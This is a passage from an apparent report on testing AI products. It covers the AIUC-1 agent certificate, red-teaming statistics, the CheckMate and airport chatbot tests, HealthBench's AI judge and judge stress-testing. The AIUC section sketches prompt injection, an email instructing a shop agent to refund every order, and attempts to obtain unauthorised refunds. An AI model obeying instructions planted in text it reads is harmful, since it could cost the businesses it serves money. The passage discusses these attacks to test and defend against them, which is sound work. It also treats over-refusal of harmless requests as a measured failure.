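Long outputs are another problem, apart from any preference judges have for longer answers. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), tests of AI judges typically use outputs that average less than 500 tokens. A judge's published accuracy may therefore not show how well it grades a 20-page report. Huang and colleagues left open-ended summaries out of their test because they found no reliable enough way to score long ones without depending on a particular judge.

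Planted facts avoid much of this difficulty. The tester inserts a sentence into the correspondence, such as "the kettle arrived on 3 March and we used it that evening", and records the correct answer before the test. A rule in code, or a judge with a one-line reference answer, can then check the reply without reading the 40 emails.

The planted sentence must be the only source of the answer, and nothing else in the thread may contradict it. It should also share few words with the question, for the reason given in *NoLiMa*. Models invent more answers as inputs grow, so some threads should contain no planted fact, making the right reply a request for the date. A lucky guess can still pass, since the shop's assistant has only a few possible answers. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a way to catch such guesses in texts of up to a million characters, by requiring the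 model to cite the planted evidence as well as answer the question.

Planted facts can't show whether a summary of a long complaint is fair or leaves out something important. To check this, a person can mark the relevant passages in advance and give the judge only those. This takes expert time, and the judge can't check claims in the summary that come from unmarked passages. A person still needs to read a sample of the full threads.

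## Adversarial testing: the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents

A long input may contain text that someone wrote to mislead the product. One of the 40 emails in the kettle thread could include an instruction for the shop's assistant to refund every order. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. It succeeds when the product follows instructions in text that it should only read. An assistant that can only write replies can at worst send a bad one, but an agent that can issue refunds could lose the shop money.

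Testers look for such weaknesses through adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which they design inputs to make the product fail. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, requires this testing every three months. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also has an insurance business, launched the certificate in 2025.

### Six areas and six outside tests

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the 15 July version of the standard. That version has 51 requirements, some of them optional, not counting two retired entries.

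| Area | Requirements | What they cover, for example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Keeping one customer's data from another |
| B. Security | 10 | Resisting attacks and limiting what the agent can do |
| C. Safety | 12 | Preventing harmful or off-topic outputs |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Preventing false statements and unsafe use of tools |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Keeping logs and planning for failures |
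| F. Society | 2 | Preventing help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Most of the 51 call for a policy, a safeguard or a record. Six call for outside experts to test the agent at least once a quarter:

- **B001:** resistance to adversarial inputs, including prompt injection.
- **C010, C011 and C012:** harmful outputs, off-topic outputs and any further risks that the company has identified itself.
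- **D002:** false statements, or "hallucinations".
- **D004:** unsafe tool calls, such as unauthorised actions or access to restricted data.

The two requirements on society rely on tests by the developer of the underlying model, so they provide little evidence about the finished product.

AIUC uses the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund to show how safeguards and tests fit together. Under D003, the company restricts the agent to approved tools, caps the number or value of transactions and logs every call. Under D004, testers then try to get a refund they should not receive. If the kitchen shop's software blocks any refund above 100, each successful attack costs the shop at most 100, whatever the model writes. An auditor can check that limit in the code, which is stronger evidence than a hundred failed attempts to get a larger refund.

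### How a company gets the certificate

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes four steps. The company defines which product the certificate will cover, gathers evidence of its safeguards, has the product tested and fixes the weaknesses, and receives a final report with the certificate. According to AIUC's submission, auditors it has accredited check the safeguards, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says the auditors review code, settings and logs from the live product.

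AIUC also helps applicants close gaps before it tests their products, as the auditor Schellman explains in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance. This probably improves the products, but it means AIUC tests repairs it has advised on.

Mindgard, which sells adversarial testing software, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that the certificate lasts 12 months if the agent passes its quarterly tests. The company found no published procedure for an agent that fails one. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

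The standard requires companies to test significant changes internally and have a named person approve them, but the next quarterly outside test may be almost three months away. AIUC itself recommends that banks reassess an agent when its underlying model, instructions or tools change.

### UiPath's 2,000 scenarios

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced its certificate on 9 March 2026. The announcement (UiPath, 2026) covers the products Agents, Autopilot and IXP, which extracts data from documents. Outside evaluators tested them on more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios", and the tests continue every quarter. Schellman carried out the audit. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* lists the risks as false statements, tool misuse, data leaks, prompt injection and inappropriate content.

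In November 2025, UiPath (2025) reported more than 1,000 scenarios. By mid-2026, Mindgard reported more than 5,000. Both figures may be right, because Mindgard says that AIUC adds scenarios every quarter. Mindgard also points out that many scenarios are variations on the same attack. Even if 2,000 were different, dividing them equally among three products and five risks would leave only about 133 for each risk in each product.

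Sources also differ on who got the certificate first. TechIntelPro said UiPath did, but AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani called UiPath only the first "enterprise automation company" to get it, according to BriefGlance's *UiPath Sets AI Security Bar with First-of-its-Kind Agent Certification*. Mindgard names ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. That fits the dates better, since TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) appeared two weeks before UiPath's announcement. In November 2026 the accounting software company BlackLine claimed to be the first "agentic financial operations platform" to get the certificate, as Bramwell reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

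The public therefore knows which products UiPath had tested, who audited them and roughly how many scenarios the testers used. UiPath did not say in its announcements how many scenarios the products failed, how serious the failures were or how many it fixed before it received the certificate. The products probably failed some scenarios, since Schellman writes that the process showed where additional safeguards could strengthen UiPath's systems. Sensiba says that clients receive the test results with the audit report, so a buyer can ask to see them.

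The July 2026 text also sets no maximum failure rate for any of the six outside tests. For false statements, the evidence a company must supply is a report of the results, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. Under a literal reading, a company whose agent invents facts in 30% of its answers could meet D002 by testing every quarter, recording the results and tracking its repairs. Mindgard warns that a failed quarterly test puts the certificate at risk, which suggests that AIUC may apply a stricter rule in private, but buyers cannot find out what that rule is.

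Keeping some details secret is reasonable, because a published list of successful attacks would help attackers, and under B001, companies are supposed to restrict access to their test records. But publishing the failure rate and pass mark for each risk would help an attacker very little. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a bank's evidence for a high-risk system may include acceptance criteria and results. Buyers of certified agents would benefit from the same information.

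### One success in 100 tries

Suppose testers make 500 attacks on the shop's assistant and 10 succeed, an attack success rate of 2%. If one customer conversation in 1,000 is an attack of similar skill, attacks will cause a failure in about one conversation in 50,000, not in 2% of conversations. The test doesn't measure how often the assistant makes mistakes in the other 999 conversations in every 1,000, where customers make ordinary requests such as returning a kettle.

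A more skilled team might succeed 20% of the time against the same assistant, and an inexperienced one might never succeed. The number of tries matters just as much, and the arithmetic is the same as for rare failures. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success |
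|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

A tester could truthfully report the same product as 99% resistant to a single try or 37% resistant to 100 tries. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can try again without consequence. A shop that blocks an account after five suspicious messages makes a long series of tries harder, and a test of the whole product should include that safeguard.

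These figures assume that each try has the same chance of success. Repeating an attack can work because replies vary from run to run, as IMDA also found in a 2026 red-teaming challenge. But real attackers also learn from each refusal, which can make later tries more successful, and an attack that the product blocks with a fixed rule will fail every time.

An average rate can hide this difference. Suppose testers try 100 different attacks 100 times each, and 100 of the 10,000 tries succeed. Every attack might work about once in 100 tries, or one attack might work every time and the other 99 never. In the second case, anyone who learns the successful attack will get through on the first try. The overall success rate is 1% in both cases, so testers should also report the results for each attack.

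One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which is enough to fail a hard gate. A low success rate is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these testers rarely succeeded with these methods and this many tries. Success rates are most useful for comparisons. If the rate falls from 20% to 2% after a repair, with the same team making the same effort both times, the repair probably helped, although the team should also try attacks that the developers haven't seen.

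### The cost of refusing too much

An assistant that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that the product should be able to answer. Some of the harmless requests in the test should resemble attacks, such as "My kettle gave me a shock, what should I do?", which mentions a danger but comes from a customer who needs an answer.

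Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, 20 of them attacks, and is choosing between two filters:

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per month | 0.2 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused per month | about 798 | about 100 |

The strict filter prevents about one more successful attack every five weeks but turns away almost 700 more customers a month. That may be worthwhile if an attack exposes every customer's address, but not if it produces only a rude reply. A test that reports only the first row of the table would always make the strict filter look better.

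None of AIUC-1's six outside tests explicitly covers over-refusal. The standard does include an optional check of how often an input filter blocks harmless messages. A company could perhaps add over-refusal to the risks it defines for itself under C012.

### CheckMate and the airport chatbot

Two tests from Singapore's pilot took different approaches to attacks and ordinary users. CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that lets people forward suspicious messages on WhatsApp and find out whether they are scams or false claims. Its agent can search the web and scan links before it gives a verdict. The British testing firm Advai examined it in three stages, which the AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes:

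1. Advai ran 450 ready-made prompts, 400 from two public test sets and 50 of its own, to get a first impression.
2. Its experts wrote 386 prompts aimed at CheckMate's particular risks, such as a scam message with small changes that might make the agent call it genuine.
3. Language models produced 380 variations on the experts' prompts, which Advai ran in 1,112 queries to estimate how often the weaknesses appeared.

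The ready-made prompts were a weak guide to how well CheckMate resisted attacks, because they did not reflect its instructions and checks. The experts' prompts were more relevant but time-consuming. Advai spent 115 hours on human evaluation, or about 18 minutes for each of the 386 prompts if all that time went on them. It spent another 16 hours building the process for generating variations.

CheckMate resisted many kinds of attack. Advai and CheckMate attribute this partly to the product's design, which allows only one message at a time, restricts the possible outputs and reviews inputs and outputs separately. The same model might have done worse in an open-ended chat. A scammer also has to fool both the agent and the recipient, and a message altered enough to fool the agent may no longer convince the recipient.

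All three sets of prompts were hostile, although CheckMate also listed accuracy in normal use as a risk. The published account gives no false-alarm rate. A service that called every message a scam would never approve a disguised scam, but it would also tell people to ignore genuine messages from their bank.

At Changi Airport, PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate, violence and illegal activities. Its tool generated a prompt, scored the reply and refined the next attempt. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that the work took the tester and the airport about 50 hours each, plus roughly a week for the chatbot's developer to connect the systems. Automation let PRISM Eval send 70 times as many prompts as Advai's experts wrote. But prompts refined from one another are not independent, so they provide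 less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would.

An AI judge scored the replies from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information. PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. The success rate depends on this threshold. If 10 replies in 1,000 scored 3 or more and another 40 scored 2, the success rate would be 1% at a threshold of 3 and 5% at a threshold of 2.

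PRISM Eval also reports the average number of steps an attack needs to succeed. This average reflects the effort involved better than a success rate does, but it is easy to misread. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try needs 100 tries on average, yet about half of attackers will succeed within 69. Testers must also explain how they count attacks that never succeed, since leaving them out makes the product look easier to break.

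The airport had no accepted standard for how many steps were enough. PRISM Eval compared the chatbot with underlying models on its own leaderboard, but those models lack the chatbot's filters and documents, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the chatbot is safe enough for the public. The firm acknowledged that its tool was designed largely for models and needed more techniques suited to complete applications.

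Guardrails AI's simulated conversations, described earlier, covered travellers who weren't attacking the agent. The firm argues that fixed question sets and attacks cover only a small part of what users do, and that testers also need unusual conversations that look normal. It counted a refusal as a failure if the airport's documents contained the answer, so the airport could check whether its safeguards interfered with ordinary questions. The CheckMate test could not show this.

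A certificate for an agent needs both kinds of evidence. Advai's experience also suggests caution about even a large number of AIUC scenarios if they do not fit the agent's own tools and permissions. For example, thousands of attacks on a voice agent would reveal little about whether the shop's assistant can be persuaded to give a refund.

### A certifier with an insurance business

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and has an insurance business that relies on them. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step. An AI company also chooses its own auditor and decides which agent to submit, so auditors have a reason to be easy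 to work with. UiPath helped write the standard that it later met.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues in an interview with Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that insurers helped to create electrical safety testing and car crash tests, and that agents that pass AIUC's audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, expects insurance to discipline companies faster than any written framework, because companies can't deploy an agent that nobody will insure.

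The argument has some force, because a company that pays for failures has a reason to find out how often they happen, a reason the rating agencies largely lacked. But Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and earns commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low.

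In an invented example, AIUC might earn a 15,000 commission on a 100,000 premium, plus a 5,000 bonus if claims stay low. If a careless test then leads to a claim of a million, the insurer pays it and AIUC loses the bonus. AIUC could also lose the insurer's business, which may matter more. Still, the insurer has the stronger interest in accurate tests, so the founders' reply would be more convincing if the insurer saw the full results and could reject an agent that AIUC had passed.

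Insurance also covers only some of the failures that matter. Companies can get the certificate without buying a policy. A customer who believes a wrong answer about her kettle and buys a new one will probably never make a claim, so the mistake costs the insurer nothing. An insurer can also charge more for a risky agent, which protects the insurer but not the agent's users.

In its submission, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", and says certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement. In October 2026, AIUC began offering a joint certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The joint certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the institute's established review of a company's security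 and other controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

Having a separate firm run the attacks would reduce the conflict more directly. AIUC could also publish failure rates, pass marks and the share of applicants it rejects. Once enough policies have expired, insurers could compare claims for certified and uncertified agents of the same type. If certified agents caused just as many losses, the tests would be missing the failures that cost money.

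## An AI judge checked against doctors: HealthBench

In Singapore's pilot, nobody outside the testing firms could find out how often the AI judges were wrong. OpenAI published far more about the judge in HealthBench, its test of how well AI systems answer health questions. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI launched the test in May 2025 with 5,000 conversations and said AI models already answered its examples better than experts did. A group of 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with more than 48,000 criteria in all. Researchers mostly use HealthBench to grade underlying models, but a company could check the judge for its own product in the same way.

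### How one answer gets its score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points are for things a good answer should contain, and negative points are for errors and risks. The judge reads the conversation and the answer with one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

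Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a British version of the test that anyone can run, illustrates the scoring with the example of a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles. The table shows the scores for the example's answer and for a second, invented answer that ignores her fear and makes up a clinical fact.

| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
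|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tells her to ask a professional about doses | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 22** | | **22 (100%)** | **8 (36%)** |

If the judge overlooks the made-up fact, the second answer gets 16 points, or 73%, so one wrong verdict doubles its score. An answer that did everything else right but made up a fact would still score 14 out of 22, or 64%. A clinic that considers made-up facts unacceptable would need, besides the total, a hard gate that fails any answer containing one.

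### The check on the judge

OpenAI's judge was its model GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the data from OpenAI's check, which had four steps:

1. OpenAI used 34 general criteria, on matters such as referring emergencies. Several doctors had validated these "consensus criteria".
2. Doctors marked whether an AI-written answer met a given criterion. In all, 186 doctors gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. About 94% of the cases had exactly two doctors.
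3. GPT-4.1 marked the same cases.
4. OpenAI compared the judge's verdicts with the doctors', and the doctors' verdicts with one another's.

The doctors marked 77% of criteria as met, so raw agreement would flatter a lenient judge. OpenAI instead used a measure called macro F1, which starts with a separate F1 for each kind of verdict:

F1 = (2 × correct verdicts of that kind) / (2 × correct verdicts of that kind + all wrong verdicts)

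Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so both verdicts count equally even if one is rare. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese successor to HealthBench, also uses it for this reason.

Suppose doctors mark 77 criteria as met and 23 as not met. A judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44. A second judge gets 66 of the 77 and 13 of the 23 right. Its raw agreement is 79%, barely better than the first judge's 77%, but its macro F1 is 0.71.

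GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, almost the same as the second judge, although its mix of mistakes may have been different. The second judge wrongly accepts 10 of the 23 unmet criteria, so a judge with a macro F1 of 0.71 can have a true-fail rate of only 57%. The developers of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar ran into this problem when they tested five judges on 6,853 of HealthBench's labelled cases. *MAM-AI* (2026) reports that lenient judges were nearly perfect on met criteria and very poor on unmet ones, so the developers compared the judges on the two rates separately.

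The doctors scored lower than GPT-4.1. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) repeated the check with a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B. They reported a macro F1 of 0.698 for the judge and 0.672 for the doctors measured against one another.

### Results by theme

HealthBench divides its conversations into seven themes, and the doctors' macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across them. Doctors disagreed most often about whether an answer sought missing information (30% of cases) and least often about whether it expressed suitable uncertainty (19%). They disagreed about emergency referrals in 26% of cases. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, about the same range as agreement among the doctors.

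An average of 0.709 is therefore a poor guide for a product that mainly tells people whether to call an ambulance. Only 482 of the 5,000 conversations are about emergency referrals, so even serious failures in them would have little effect on a model's total score.

*AI Consilium* (2026) argues that testers should validate a judge separately on each criterion, and cites an experiment in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found a similar pattern with a judge that picks the better of two answers. The judge's agreement with doctors, measured by kappa, was about 0.6 for both clinical soundness and clarity, but only 0.31 for safety. The doctors agreed with one another no better on safety, the most important quality, so their verdicts are a weak reference for it.

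### As good as another doctor

An AI judge can agree with doctors as often as they agree with one another and still make many mistakes. Suppose two doctors grade 100 cases and disagree on 22, as HealthBench's doctors roughly did. A judge that is right on all 78 undisputed cases, and matches one of the two doctors on each of the others, agrees with 89% of the doctors' individual verdicts. A judge that only matches the doctors' 78% agreement with each other could be wrong on 11 of the 78 undisputed cases, or one in seven.

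GPT-4.1 probably made a fair number of mistakes on cases where the doctors agreed, although Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that its macro F1 of 0.709 mainly reflects a ceiling set by the doctors' disagreement. That ceiling is probably higher. If both doctors answer "met" in 66 of the 100 cases and "not met" in 12, the overall share of "met" verdicts is 77%, as in HealthBench. A judge that got every undisputed case right would then have a macro F1 of at least 0.81, whatever it answered on the other 22. The same arithmetic gives 0.69 for one doctor against the other, close to the 0.672 that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured.

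### Errors that no criterion covers

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it is given. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested HealthBench's criteria by planting errors in answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 of the questions, and another model inserted a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, and left the rest unchanged. The same judge then graded both versions on the same rubric.

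The most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the original beat the flawed version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses, which were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. Two other judges gave similar results, because the main problem was that no criterion mentioned the changed fact. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own, but a rubric with no criterion about the dose will miss a wrong dose of either kind.

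Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs with tied scores, this caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

OpenAI has since released a successor, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on it even when they have unlimited time and internet access. The new test's rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in the original. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, these shorter rubrics separated original from flawed answers hardly better than chance. GPT-5.4's score is therefore weak evidence that its answers contain fewer dangerous errors than doctors' answers, though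 it may well be better than doctors at these tasks.

Some of the criteria are also wrong. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric took away 8 points for good first-aid advice. Another gave 7 points for telling a patient to stop a medicine and took away 10 for the same advice.

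Other criteria are right in one country and wrong in another. In a conversation about chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the Japanese emergency number. Its answer scored 51% on a translated rubric that required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 84% on the Japanese one. The judge could have applied both rubrics correctly and still produced this gap. Hisada and colleagues found that the ranking of 18 models stayed much the same with either set of rubrics, so faulty criteria may matter little when comparing models. They matter far more for a certificate, because with a pass mark of 60%, this answer would fail on the translated rubric and pass on the Japanese one.

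HealthBench also provides no evidence about patients' health. Most of the conversations are synthetic, as *Medmarks* (2026) notes, and no patient acted on the answers. To find out whether higher scores mean better care, researchers would have to follow patients who used higher- and lower-scoring versions of a product. The score may partly reward thoroughness for its own sake, since 39% of the criteria concern completeness. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained a model on medical text, its score rose by 10 points but its answers became 56% longer. Adjusted for length, the gain was 4.6 points.

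### The same model under different judges

The check on GPT-4.1 covered 34 general criteria, but the full score depends on more than 48,000 specific ones. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed why this matters by grading OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b with two other judges and comparing the results with OpenAI's.

| Part of HealthBench | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
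| All conversations | 53.0% | 59.9% | 69.3% |
| Hard conversations | 22.8% | 34.4% | 50.2% |
| Consensus criteria only | 90.6% | 84.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma had done about as well as GPT-4.1 in the check against doctors, but it was stricter on the general criteria and more lenient on the specific ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct its scores. The model being graded had to answer the questions again for the two new judges. That is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gemma's 59.9% is higher than the score OpenAI reported even when the model reasoned for longer.

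The size of the difference also depends on the system being graded. Using a small judge, GPT-4o mini, Inspect Evals scored the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo at 22%, compared with 16% in OpenAI's results, but scored the much stronger o3 at about 50%, compared with 60%. The o3 figure comes from only 250 conversations, though chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. A judge that scores weak and strong systems closer together could hide much of the improvement in a new product. Inspect Evals had compared three judges on OpenAI's check and found no significant difference between them, so the check is not sensitive enough to be the only basis for choosing a judge.

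Here too, judges agree more on rankings than on scores. *MedPsy* (2026) reports that three judges put its main models in the same order but gave them different scores. A company that wants to know whether its new product meets a pass mark needs an accurate score, which requires doctors to grade a sample of that product's own answers. Choosing the newest or largest judge does not remove this need. When Hisada and colleagues compared nine judge configurations with doctors' verdicts, the small Qwen3.8-27B came first with 0.851 and GPT-6.1-Sol came last with 0.795.

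Some judges barely respond to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 17% of cases with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA.

### When two doctors differ

If one doctor says "met" and the other says "not met", the judge has to contradict one of them. Whether that counts as an error depends on why the doctors disagree.

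Borgohain and Mariathas found that it made little difference which doctor was grading, and that the question mattered more. Doctors disagreed in 28% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and in 13% when it had neither problem. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, with disagreement again at 13%. Testers can therefore prevent some disagreement by writing clearer questions, although unclear questions explain only about 3% of the variation. Part of the rest may be doctors' own inconsistency, but the study couldn't measure this because no doctor graded the same case twice.

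One way to handle the remaining disagreement is a majority vote. This is simple, but it needs at least three doctors, and most of HealthBench's cases had two. It also treats a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one. The choice of which expert opinion to compare a judge with can greatly change the result. In their review of AI judges in healthcare, Li and colleagues mention one that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

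In adjudication, a further expert or group settles each disagreement. Hisada and colleagues did this, and all nine of their AI judges matched the settled verdicts more often than the two doctors had matched each other (75.6%). This does not show that the judges were better than doctors. If the adjudicators sided with one of the two doctors on each disagreement, the average doctor matched the settled verdicts about 88% of the time. A fair comparison would measure judges and individual doctors against the same settled verdicts. Adjudication suits hard gates, where someone has to decide what counts as a failure, but it costs more and can present a real difference of opinion as a fact.

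The third option is to keep every verdict and report the spread. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report that their judge agreed with doctors on 77% of the 576 pairs of answers where the doctors were unanimous, and on 62% of all 1,325 pairs. A doctor agreed with other doctors on 58% of the full set. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines a version of this option in which people mark every verdict they consider reasonable. The judge is then clearly wrong only if it picks a verdict that nobody marked.

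The most informative figures for a certificate are the judge's error rates on cases where the experts agreed and the share of cases where they didn't. At the kitchen shop, two reviewers might disagree about whether "you may be outside the returns period" tells the customer that her 30 days have passed. Neither verdict from the judge should then count as an error. The shop should decide whether "may be" is good enough and rewrite the criterion accordingly.

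### Piloting a rubric and then freezing it

People often discover what they want from a rubric only after they have used it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening when nine professionals tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a task. People mark a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the automatic checks that best match their marks. The participants kept refining their criteria as they graded, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The paper calls this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to see outputs to work out their criteria, partly because some failures are hard to imagine in advance.

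Suppose a reviewer at the shop has passed 200 replies, then reads one that gives the right rule but sends the customer to the kettle's manufacturer. She decides this is a failure and adds a criterion. Several of the 200 may have had the same fault, so the pass rate now mixes two standards. If she keeps adding criteria during the real test, she may also end up adjusting the standard to suit the product.

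To fix this, reviewers let the criteria drift during a pilot. They grade a first batch, then revise the rubric and regrade the batch until they stop making changes. Then they freeze the rubric and test the product on new inputs.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, describe a strict pilot for software that writes notes on medical consultations. Twenty clinicians covered 823 cases. For each case, a clinician chose the best and worst of three to five notes and wrote a rubric, and an AI judge then scored both notes three times. The rubric counted as valid only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed, so almost half did not reproduce the preferences of the clinician who wrote them. Even a pass showed only that the judge could use the rubric to tell the best note from the worst,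 which is much easier than deciding whether a borderline note is good enough.

Letting AI models revise the rubric without human labels is risky. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the model Opus freely revised a rubric for grading reports. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mainly because Opus kept adding demands that reports also propose repairs. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports worked much better, but further revisions by Opus undid the improvement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI judges agree more with one another, but not with people.

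Testers can still correct a frozen rubric. Medical guidelines change, and HealthBench's contradictory criteria need correcting. But each correction creates a new version of the test, and scores on the old and new versions are comparable only after testers have graded the old answers again.

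## Stress tests of AI judges: the Judge Reliability Harness

A judge can match the experts on every reply in a validation sample and still be grading the wrong thing. Suppose reviewers at the kitchen shop grade 50 replies, and the 40 good ones are long while the 10 bad ones are short. A judge that passes long replies and fails short ones would agree with the reviewers on all 50. If the shop then tells its assistant to answer more briefly, the judge will start failing good replies, a problem the original check would not have revealed.

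A larger sample doesn't necessarily help. The doctors who checked HealthBench's judge gave more than 60,000 verdicts, but they and the judge saw each answer only as the model had written it. Agreement on one set of outputs is also a poor guide to agreement on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three public test sets, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on one and 20th on another.

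To find out what a judge responds to, testers have to change an answer's form and its content separately. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for this, which the team developed at the American research organisation RAND and published in March 2026. The software makes altered copies of graded outputs and measures how often a judge gives them the correct verdict.

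### One reply in four versions

Suppose the shop's assistant gives the kettle customer this reply, which passes the rubric: "The 30-day limit for returning opened goods has passed. If the kettle is faulty, we will repair or replace it free within two years of purchase. Reply with your order number to arrange this." A tester makes four versions of it.

| Version | What the customer would read | Sound verdict |
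|---|---|---|
| Reformatted | The same words, with a blank line after each sentence | Pass |
| Reworded | "It's too late to send back a kettle you've opened, because the limit is 30 days. We'll still fix or swap a faulty one at no charge for two years from purchase. Send us your order number and we'll set it up." | Pass |
| Padded | The original reply after two sentences thanking her and saying how annoying kettle trouble can be | Pass |
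| One fact reversed | "The 30-day limit for returning opened goods has not passed", followed by the rest of the original | Fail |

A judge that passes everything gets three of these four right, so an average over all the versions would overstate its reliability. The report should therefore give the result for the reversed fact separately. Testers should also correct some bad replies, because a judge that fails everything would seem just as consistent on the uncorrected versions.

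The expected verdicts depend on the rubric. If the shop's rubric required replies to stay under 50 words, the padded version should fail.

### How the software builds its tests

The harness uses a language model to write most of the altered copies. Three tests change only the layout, by adding or removing blank lines, inserting extra spaces or indenting lines. Others reword, lengthen or shorten the output. A "label flip" rewrites the output so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. The harness also sends the judge some unchanged outputs again to measure how much its verdicts vary on their own. When the judge grades on a scale, a model writes new answers aimed at each grade.

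Altering the record of an agent's actions takes more work because a single changed message may contradict what happens later. One model plans a series of edits to the record, a second makes them, and a third keeps a running summary so that later edits fit earlier ones. Half the altered records contain a new violation, and in the other half the edits steer the agent towards acceptable behaviour.

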